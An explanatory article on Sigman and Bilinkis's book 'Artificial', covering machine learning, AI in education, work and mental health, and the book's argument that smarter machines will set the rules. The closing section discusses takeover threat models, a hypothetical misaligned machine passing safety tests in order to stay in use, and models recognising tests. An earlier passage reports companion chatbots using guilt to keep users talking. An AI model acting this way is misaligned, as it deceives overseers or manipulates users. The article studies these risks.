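# Artificial, by Mariano Sigman and Santiago Bilinkis: the book's arguments about AI and their reception

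## The authors, the book and its explanation of how machines learn

*Artificial: La nueva inteligencia y el contorno de lo humano* ("Artificial: The New Intelligence and the Contour of the Human") is a popular book in Spanish about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The neuroscientist Mariano Sigman and the entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis, both Argentine, wrote it. Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in 2023, during the first year of public excitement about the chatbot ChatGPT, which had come out on 30 November 2022. Sigman and Bilinkis state in the book that they did not use ChatGPT to write it. Martínez Ron (2023) interviewed Sigman in Madrid for the newspaper elDiario.es that October, when the book had just come out. Sigman said that an AI could not yet have written a book like it, and he would not guess whether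 that would take two years, five or ten.

### The authors

Sigman studied physics at the University of Buenos Aires, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in New York and did postdoctoral work at the Collège de France in Paris. He then founded the Integrative Neuroscience Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires and, in 2014, a second laboratory at Torcuato Di Tella University, according to MUNTREF's *Mariano Sigman*, a biography on the site of an Argentine university museum where he has directed art and science projects. Neurotree's *Mariano Sigman*, an entry in an online family tree of neuroscientists, dates his time at Rockefeller to 1997–2002 and lists Stanislas Dehaene, a leading French researcher on the mind, as his postdoctoral supervisor. Sigman has had a solid research career and won several international awards, but the publisher's description of him as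 "one of the world's most renowned neuroscientists" is advertising, and there is no obvious way to check it.

The author notes in the American edition of Sigman and Bilinkis's *Artificial* describe Sigman as one of the directors of the Human Brain Project, a European research programme with a budget of about a billion euros. IMBES's *Mariano Sigman*, a profile from a society for research on the brain and education, describes him as the only Latin American among them. MUNTREF describes his job more narrowly, as director of the project's "Decision making program". CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists 116 participants and thirteen subprojects for the first phase, and no participant has an Argentine address. Sigman could still have had a role through another institution or at a later stage. MUNTREF's description is probably the most reliable, and it doesn't imply that he ran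 the whole project. The American edition's note describes his role in the present tense, although the project ended in September 2023, before that edition appeared.

Bilinkis trained as an economist, with a gold medal from the University of San Andrés, and became a businessman. In 1997 he co-founded Officenet, which sold office supplies in Argentina and Brazil and which the American chain Staples later bought, as Hadad (2026) recounts in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*. Several other technology companies followed. He is now best known for explaining technology to the public, on the radio, in newspaper columns and in two earlier books. According to the author notes, he studied AI, robotics and neuroscience "alongside" the world's most renowned scientists at Singularity University in Silicon Valley. He attended as a student, on a 2010 programme, though "alongside"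 could suggest he was one of the scientists. Despite its name, Singularity University is a private training organisation.

### The book

The book has a short prologue, eleven chapters, an epilogue and a glossary, and runs to 232 pages in the American edition. Miranda Baires (2025), in *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, a review in a Salvadoran university journal, follows its course from the wartime origins of computing, through neural networks and conversation with chatbots, to education, work, psychology and the dangers of more powerful machines. The early history takes in the mathematician Alan Turing and Eliza, a conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. (Miranda Baires calls Enigma Turing's machine. It was the German cipher machine, and Turing helped to design the device that broke its settings. The slip may well be the reviewer's own.)

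Penguin Random House has issued two descriptions of Sigman and Bilinkis's *Artificial* (2023) that share most of their sentences but differ in tone. In the audiobook description, the publisher promises a way to approach AI "without fear", then asks whether the technology will be an Aladdin's lamp or a Pandora's box and whether we are walking along the edge of a precipice. On the publisher's American page for Sigman and Bilinkis, the approach is "from empathy", which becomes "keeping an open mind" in the English text below it. This version keeps the lamp but omits the box and the precipice, and it adds a question about whether things made by people will gain in value. In both descriptions, the authors urge caution and shun pessimism.

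Both descriptions also say that this is not a book of oracles or predictions. That is a little odd, because Sigman and Bilinkis predict that machines will at some point be the most intelligent species on the planet and will set the rules.

### Telling the machine what to maximise

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies them by connection strengths called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. In training, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and the computer uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve the score. The computer makes all those changes and repeats the process millions of times. Neural networks were a marginal research field for decades. According to Miranda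 Baires's summary of the book, that changed because of graphics processors, which run many calculations at once, and the internet, which supplied the data.

Sigman and Bilinkis reduce the process to a division of labour. In a passage that Miranda Baires quotes, they write that the human part is to define the *función de valor*, or value function, which sets what the network must maximise: "Once we tell it the what, the AI finds the how."

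The board game Go is one of the clearest examples. Two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. The possible positions outnumber the atoms in the universe, as Giacaglia notes in *AlphaGo*, so no program can work through them all. Yet the "what" fits on one line and includes no advice about how to play: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for any move before the end.

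AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned how to win at Go in stages. DeepMind first trained a network on the games of strong human players until it could predict their next move fairly well. The program then played against versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to +1, the reward for a win, more likely. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program looked ahead along the moves that the first network rated highly and used the second to judge the resulting positions. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Miranda Baires dates the match with Lee to 2015, perhaps confusing it with the match against Fan. Giacaglia writes that software first beat a human at Go in October 2015, but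 that was only the first win against a professional on a full board without a handicap.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games. Telos, a Spanish technology magazine, explains that AlphaGo had a great deal of Go knowledge built in, and that Google wanted to see what a program could do with none. AlphaZero is given the rules and starts with random weights, so its first moves are nearly random. Before each move, it runs a look-ahead search guided by its current network, and the search usually finds a slightly better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, training shifts the network's move preferences towards the moves the search preferred. It also shifts the network's forecast of the result, v, towards the actual result, z, by reducing the error (z − v)². If the forecast was 0.2 and the player to move won (z = 1), the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If that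 player lost (z = −1), the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the correction is larger. The improved network then guides a better search, and because AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent improves by the same amount.

The method also worked in chess, where AlphaZero beat the program Stockfish. Machines were already far ahead of people at the game. Telos gives the ratings of the time as 3,228 for Stockfish and 2,837 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 391 points means the stronger side should score about 90% of the available game points, though ratings for people and programs come from separate pools and are only roughly comparable.

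The forecast v is what specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, call a value function. The book uses the term for something else. In the technical literature the value of a state s is the total future reward that the system can expect from there if it goes on acting as it does:

V(s) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now. In Go, rewards don't have to be shrunk and the only one comes at the end, so V is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a player has a 60% chance of winning, V is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the forecast in the example above. Course material from the University of Žilina in Slovakia loosely describes this as a network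 learning to predict the chances of winning from a given state.

People supply the reward, and the machine learns the value. Sigman and Bilinkis use *función de valor* to mean the reward, or the whole objective built from it. This does little harm in a popular book, but reward and value can go wrong separately. In the game that Lee won, AlphaGo still put its own chances at around 70% for several moves after its decisive mistake. Its objective was fine but its forecast was bad, which more training tends to fix. A system can also forecast very well but pursue an objective that leaves out something its makers cared about. More training then makes it better at pursuing the wrong objective. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend, is mostly about this second problem.

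The "what" is much harder to state for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, because nobody has a formula that gives +1 to a good answer. Engineers therefore start with a substitute goal, which is to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the last word of "The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires" is hidden and the model gives "Aires" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model gives it only 0.01, the loss is about 4.61, more than forty times as much, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising its negative, so the book's talk of maximising still applies.

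Nothing in that formula compares the text with the world, so a fluent falsehood can be a very probable continuation. This is part of the reason chatbots "hallucinate", or invent what they do not know, which the authors list among their vices. Sigman told Martínez Ron that GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, does not provide truths, and agreed that it is more useful as a sparring partner for one's own ideas.

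A second round of training uses human judgement. People see two answers to the same prompt (the instruction or question given to the model) and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train another network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores two points more than B, the probability is about 88%. Engineers then train the language model further to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for departing too far from how it behaved before this step.

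The "we" in "we tell it the what" includes the people who wrote the text, those who compared the answers, and the company that told them what to look for. Miranda Baires remarks that whoever defines the value function also puts biases and interests into it, and these would enter through the choices of all those people. Sigman gave a gentler picture in the interview. He said that neural networks do not really work like programs but hold a set of rules that coexist, much as a hungry person wants to eat and also knows not to take someone else's food. This is a fair description of how a trained model often behaves, but during training the coexisting demands generally have to be combined into a single number, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

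### The pupil and the teacher

In another passage that Miranda Baires quotes, Sigman and Bilinkis call it a great fallacy to hold the common conviction that machines cannot exceed human intelligence because people conceived, designed and trained them. They write that "we know that the pupil can surpass the teacher". They add that neural networks can distinguish features that people cannot tell apart and learn things nobody has taught them.

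The argument is sound as far as it goes. The intuition is that nothing made can outdo its maker, and a single counterexample refutes it. AlphaGo provided one in its second game against Lee, when it played an excellent move, the 37th, that its own model of human play estimated a person would choose about once in ten thousand times. AlphaZero is a better counterexample, although it strains the metaphor of a pupil surpassing a teacher because it had no teacher. It was given the rules, the score, a learning procedure and a great many processors, none of which limits it to human strength. Copying would impose that limit, because a network trained only to predict expert moves would, at its most accurate, play like the experts.

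Sigman offers a consoling view of such defeats. He told Martínez Ron that when the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, humanity beat humanity, because our ability to abstract and to build programs overcame our ability to reason with a bare brain. This fits Deep Blue well, since its engineers put in much of its chess judgement by hand. It fits AlphaZero less well, because although people built the learning program, the knowledge of Go it used to beat earlier programs had not come from any person.

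Language models fall in between. The first stage of training aims at imitation, because the loss −log p is lowest when the model's probabilities match the way people write. Even so, a model that imitates millions of writers may know more than any one of them. Human ratings can improve it further, as long as the raters can recognise a better answer. Beyond that point, the raters reward whatever looks better. Programming and mathematics are more like Go, because a test or a proof checker can determine whether an answer works. AI companies have since trained their models heavily on such tasks.

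Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks, and AlphaZero alone offers little guidance on how to build it. Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and a result nobody disputes, and a computer can play millions of games with almost no difficulty. Running a school or negotiating a treaty has none of these advantages. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned without being given the rules, as the University of Žilina material notes, but it still needed a score to measure success. DeepMind also trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess. Even in Go, a superhuman program can have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. He slowly encircled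 its stones in a pattern that it failed to recognise as a threat.

Self-play also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design or training of AI, so that each generation helps build a better one. AlphaZero updated its weights hundreds of thousands of times while learning each game, but it did not change its learning procedure, which DeepMind's researchers had written.

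## What the book expects AI to do to thinking, school, work and mental health

Sigman and Bilinkis devote part of *Artificial* to how to talk to a chatbot. In passages that Miranda Baires quotes, they call the quality of the prompt the key to the value of the result, and they expect that giving good instructions will soon be a fundamental skill. Good phrasing is not enough, because the answer fits better the more a user tells the chatbot about the situation. A bare request for a letter to a landlord produces a form letter, but a tenant who adds the clause in the lease, the date the boiler failed and what the landlord said last time may get a letter worth sending.

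The advice about background has probably held up better than the advice about phrasing. Newer models handle clumsily worded requests well, but they still can't use the details of a lease that nobody has given them.

In the interview with Martínez Ron, Sigman recommended conversing with GPT the way Socrates did with people. He said that anyone who wants to think something through needs a conversation partner, and that the conversation may produce a better question or an idea to adopt later. This fits his view of the chatbot as a sparring partner. Errors do less damage in sparring because the user is supposed to argue back, but a fifteen-year-old meeting a topic for the first time usually doesn't know enough to do that.

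The book lists invented answers and knowledge that stops at the training date among the flaws of 2023 chatbots. At its launch, ChatGPT had little information about anything after 2021. Models in 2026 still have a training cutoff, but it matters much less now because the main chatbots can search the web and read documents that the user supplies. An out-of-date answer often means that the chatbot did not check these sources.

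Invented answers are still a problem. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, an interview study of trainee science teachers, warns of misinformation and unjustified claims. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran *StudentBench*, a trial of AI tutors in which students could dispute the answers the tutors gave for their own practice questions. Students disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the model that drew the most objections. The students may have been wrong in some cases, so this figure isn't an error rate.

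### Cognitive sedentarism

*Sedentarismo cognitivo*, or cognitive sedentarism, is the book's term for losing mental abilities because machines do the mental work for us. Robinson, in *Santiago Bilinkis*, a podcast interview from the time of the book's release, compares the choice to one between a car, which carries a person who sits still, and a bicycle, which takes its rider much further than walking would but still makes the legs work. The conversation also covers older "cognitive prosthetics", which displaced some intellectual abilities and nurtured others. Writing seems a clear example, since it probably weakened memory for long texts and made long arguments possible.

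Sigman and Bilinkis ask which skills people need to keep and which they can leave to machines, so they do not object to delegation itself. An accountant who uses a calculator gets slower at long division, but this hardly matters because the accountant still knows what to divide by what and notices when an answer is ten times too large. A child who uses one before learning what division means will not notice the error. Delegation turns into sedentarism when the task was the person's main way of practicing an ability they need elsewhere.

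According to Miranda Baires, Sigman and Bilinkis want people to keep the ability to concentrate, read, use language well, and think logically and mathematically. They suggest using AI in the classroom to produce material from a particular character's point of view and to connect what pupils must learn with what already interests them. They also suggest renewing the value placed on asking good questions.

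A student who has AI draft every essay is harder to classify than the accountant. Teachers assign essays for the work of writing them, and that work draws on nearly everything on the book's list. But the student may still learn by reading and correcting the draft, so whether AI is a car or a bicycle here depends on how people learn, which the metaphor can't settle.

### Experiments on learning with AI

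Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils in school mathematics for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. The experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a comparison group had no AI. GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%.

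When the researchers then took the AI away, pupils who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. (If the comparison group had averaged 50 out of 100, that would mean 41.5.) The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm. Both tools ran on GPT-4, so this is fairly good evidence for the book's claim that the prompt determines the value of the result, although here adults wrote the prompt, not the pupils. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Pupils who overestimate their learning are unlikely to notice the problem and correct it.

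The 17% shows only that pupils failed to learn something new. The book's term also covers losing an existing ability, which is harder to show.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, got a similar result with adults in about fifteen minutes. In their first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more after it was removed without warning. They solved 57% of those three, against 74% for people who had worked alone from the start, and skipped 20%, against 11%. Part of that gap may come from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants meet that threshold. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test beforehand. The gap in solving shrank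 to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, most of the harm was among the 61% who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by the group that never had access to one. The AI can't have taught people who didn't use it, so some of these differences probably come from the kind of person who makes each choice. Participants also earned the same whatever they scored, so some may have given up simply because it didn't affect their pay.

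The closest test of the essay case found the opposite, at least on average. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and nearly all came back about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher on the second.

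Researchers usually convert such gains into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that they can compare different tests. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations on the first test and 0.21 on the later one. A gain of 0.28 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The later result is shakier, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. But more students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts that test's gain to 0.15.

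Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, but about 9% had it do the work. Graders put those students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group, or around its 93rd percentile. A week later, writing without AI, the same students scored 0.14 standard deviations below the comparison group, or around its 44th percentile. This is the pattern the book warns about, but the result comes from very few students. If about half of the 211 students had access to AI and 70% of those used it, 9% is six or seven students, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

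Everyone in that experiment also had the same 35 minutes. A student at home who has a draft in two minutes can stop working, and the lost study time may matter more than how AI affects the studying itself. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which most of the loss in exam scores was among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as classmates without AI scored just as well as those classmates.

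Northcutt and colleagues, who work at the company Handshake AI, tested AI tutoring on a larger scale in summer 2026. They assigned 2,383 participants to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos, and tested them before and after. The tests used new questions in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. AI tutoring beat the videos by about 6 percentage points, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. It came within 0.6 points of human tutoring, which met the study's standard for equivalence. The mathematics section also met that standard on its own, but the verbal section did not. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session. The AI tutors worked from fairly simple prompts, but they also received each student's mistakes from the first test, the kind of background Sigman and Bilinkis tell users to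 supply.

These results don't really contradict Bastani and colleagues. Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. They also found six experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, including the Turkish one, steering learners towards hints or explanations raised later scores. So a student who has AI explain the reading and then writes alone probably learns more than one without AI, while a student who has it draft every essay probably learns less, which good marks on the essays will hide.

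Any estimate of how much less pupils would learn over a whole education is a guess. The Turkish pupils had four sessions, and the other experiments gave people AI for an hour or less, whereas cognitive sedentarism, if it happens, would take years to develop.

### Work

Sigman and Bilinkis leave open how AI will affect employment. In a passage that Miranda Baires quotes, they ask who can guarantee that enough new jobs will appear to replace those AI destroys, and what will happen to wages. They imagine both the ancient Greek dream of a life free of chores and devoted to virtue, and mass unemployment with more poverty and inequality.

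They are more certain that this change differs in kind from earlier automation. Earlier machines mostly took over physical and routine work, and people could move to jobs that needed language, judgement and invention. Generative AI produces words, images and ideas, so it affects those jobs too. Sigman and Bilinkis write that the impact will strike "in the deepest part of humanity, in an ontological sense", meaning that it raises the question of what people are here to do.

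That could be true even if nobody loses a job. An illustrator who now spends the day correcting a machine's pictures has lost something that payroll data doesn't record. The data can be used to test the narrower worry about the number of jobs, and it provides the best evidence of harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of American workers through June 2026 using data from the payroll company ADP. It found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

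Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces human tasks. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mostly assists people. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

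Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys to compare unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Summer matters because new graduates enter the job market all at once, and recent graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. The rate did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, did not change the result.

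Both findings can be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track, but Fairlie and Wu count that person as employed. Young people may be finding it harder to enter particular careers but no harder to find work of some kind. A survey may also be too small to detect a modest rise.

Remote work may also explain the decline in junior hiring. New graduates' unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But the Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Deming suspects remote work, and an analysis by the New York Fed, part of the American central bank, also found companies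 less willing to hire new graduates into jobs that people can do from home. Fairlie and Wu found some support for this explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found their gap after accounting for remote work, so AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

There is only a rough indication so far of whether new jobs are making up for lost ones. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 what AI had done to their jobs since 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% had lost a job to AI, about 6% had found one that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. In a sample of that size, 3% is fewer than forty people. The survey also misses the problem that appears in the payroll data, because workers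 can't report a job that a company decided not to advertise.

### Mental health

Sigman and Bilinkis begin their chapter on psychology with Eliza, the conversational program of 1966. They see real promise in using AI to diagnose mental health problems early, but they also see dangers. Conversational AI keeps asking people for sensitive information, and digital platforms use algorithms to hold their attention. Among the dangers, Miranda Baires's summary lists trivial or toxic content, obsession with looks and popularity, and a false sense of being connected. Sigman and Bilinkis point to the rapid rise of anxiety, panic attacks, eating disorders and depression, especially among the young, and conclude that people have much to gain and much to lose from interacting with AI.

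Those examples mostly describe social media, and the argument needs an extra step to apply to chatbots. A conversation with a chatbot has no audience and nobody to envy, unlike a photo-sharing app, where teenagers see other people's bodies and count the approval they get. The worry about data applies more directly, because people will tell a chatbot things they would never post.

In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an online survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, 35% said they already used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. About 5.5% regularly spent hours doing so. For some young people, the alternative is no help at all. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* notes that 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care.

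The evidence for benefit comes from treatment rather than diagnosis. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten trials with 1,301 participants and finds that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. Across eight trials, they had essentially no effect on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises another pooled analysis, of 18 studies, which found reductions of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. These are useful effects for something so inexpensive. But many of the 18 studies compared chatbots with a book or a waiting list, and the participants used programs designed for therapy, which is different from confiding in a general chatbot.

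Heavy users of generative AI seem to be somewhat more depressed. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users, with a stronger link among younger people. This means a smaller increase in risk than 30%. If 20% of the other respondents were depressed, about 24.5% of daily users would be. The survey can't show which came first, and depression may well lead people to use chatbots.

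The attention-seeking that Sigman and Bilinkis describe appears in at least one kind of chatbot, the companion app, which offers friendship or romance. Robinson's interview with Bilinkis covers people falling in love with AI and the power of business models that exploit human weaknesses, which Bilinkis wanted kept out of AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or the fear of missing out, and these tactics kept people talking longer. The same paper cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so the apps may not be as addictive as their critics assume.

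The false sense of connection is perhaps the part of the book's worry that applies most to chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being.

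The effect is small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the cause could run the other way, with unhappy people seeing less of their friends and talking more to the machine. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

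## The argument that the most intelligent species sets the rules

The harms to schoolwork, jobs and mental health depend on how people use AI and how companies sell it. In chapter 11, "Entre la utopía y la distopía" ("Between Utopia and Dystopia"), Sigman and Bilinkis describe a danger that could remain even if everyone used AI sensibly. They write that the most intelligent species sets the rules. Machines may follow our directives and protect our interests in their "childhood", but at some point they will "seguramente" ("surely" or "probably") be the most intelligent species on the planet, and then "it will be they, and not we, who set the rules".

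Earlier, on page 60, the book explains why intelligence matters so much. In Miranda Baires's summary, people are not especially fast, strong or resilient, and have used their intelligence to rule other forms of life. Sigman and Bilinkis conclude that we are wise to fear whatever surpasses us, because it might decide "whether we go loose, on leashes or in cages".

Together the two chapters give an argument with four premises:

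1. Machines can come to exceed people in general intelligence.
2. People rule other species through intelligence, so whatever exceeds them may decide whether they live free, leashed or caged.
3. Machines may follow human directives only in their "childhood".
4. A machine may one day redesign its own neural network, its training and its code.

The conclusion is that machines will one day set the rules.

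Sigman and Bilinkis defend the first premise by arguing that a pupil can surpass the teacher. The other three premises need more scrutiny, and so does the step to the conclusion. Sigman and Bilinkis write on page 60 that a superior intelligence *might* decide our fate, but in chapter 11 that it *will*. "Seguramente" often means "very probably" in Spanish, so it is softer than it looks, but it qualifies only the claim that machines will become the most intelligent species, not the claim about what happens next. To get from "might" to "will", they need to assume that people will build such machines and then fail to keep them from gaining power.

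Some specialists shared the worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, makes a similar argument about gorillas, whose survival now depends more on human actions than on their own. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, an interview from April 2023, the year the book came out, presents him as having come to see his own field as an existential threat to our species.

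### From intelligence to power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability (what a system can do) with power (how far it can change the world). People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but knowledge, tools and institutions have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. On this view, AI is one more tool that adds to human power.

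A system can also have great capability and almost no power. Stockfish beats every human chess player, but people decide when tournaments take place. Whether a more general system can move money, run a factory or copy itself to another computer depends largely on the access people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to stay in control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that people's jobs will increasingly consist of working with AI and controlling it. They don't think this will require a technical breakthrough.

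They are right that the argument on page 60 skips a step, since being more intelligent is not the same as being in charge. But their historical argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because gorillas have had as long as people to accumulate technology and have accumulated almost none. Intelligence therefore seems necessary for gaining that kind of power, even if it isn't sufficient. AI systems could accumulate knowledge too. Sigman told Martínez Ron that an AI that can copy itself, with differences that make the copies fitter, begins to resemble a species, a collective that can make its own decisions.

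People may also give power away. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big company decisions. An executive could still overrule the system, but if its advice is usually better, doing so would usually cost money. After some years, the executive may also no longer know enough to tell when it is wrong. The control that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would then be mostly nominal.

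In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens finds a related gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They move from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and then to the claim that it is normal. Gradual arrival doesn't establish either of the later claims. It does give people more chances to notice a transfer of power and reverse it, which is probably the best reason to doubt the book's claim that such a transfer "will" happen. This objection doesn't refute the weaker claim on page 60, that a superior intelligence might decide how we live.

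### Whether machines would keep to our directives

Even when people state the goal correctly, the machine may learn a different one, because training rewards behaviour and different goals can produce the same behaviour in every training case.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The researchers had correctly specified the reward as getting the coin, but running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour one behaviour over the other.

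The problem is harder to spot in a more capable system. A machine that shares its makers' aims will behave well under supervision, but a machine with other aims may also behave well if it has worked out that doing so keeps it in use. Suppose the first passes a safety test every time and the second passes it 99% of the time. If an examiner initially thinks the two are equally likely, a pass raises the probability of shared aims from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%. Good conduct in the machines' "childhood" would therefore be weak evidence of how they will behave later.

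The best objection is that people don't normally discard their values when they grow up. A daughter who loves her parents doesn't stop loving them once she is stronger than they are. A machine that really cared about human interests would have a reason to preserve that concern when it redesigned itself, because a successor without it would serve those interests less well. So directives could last well beyond childhood if the machine had adopted them as its own values.

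By the same reasoning, a machine with the wrong aims would have a reason to protect them. This makes early training more important, but it doesn't show that current methods instil the values their designers intend, and the evidence on how well they do so is mixed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offers encouraging evidence. In experiments on older models, training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the test situations were very different from those in training. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate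 audits. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour therefore seems to carry over better than training on examples close to the test, which gives some support to the idea that a machine can keep following its directives in new situations. However, the test dilemmas were fictional and very different from a real chance to escape control.

Anthropic has also made a formal case that its current models are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed misalignment that is severe and present in all situations, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower problems. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger. The possibility of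 sudden change is close to the book's worry about what follows childhood.

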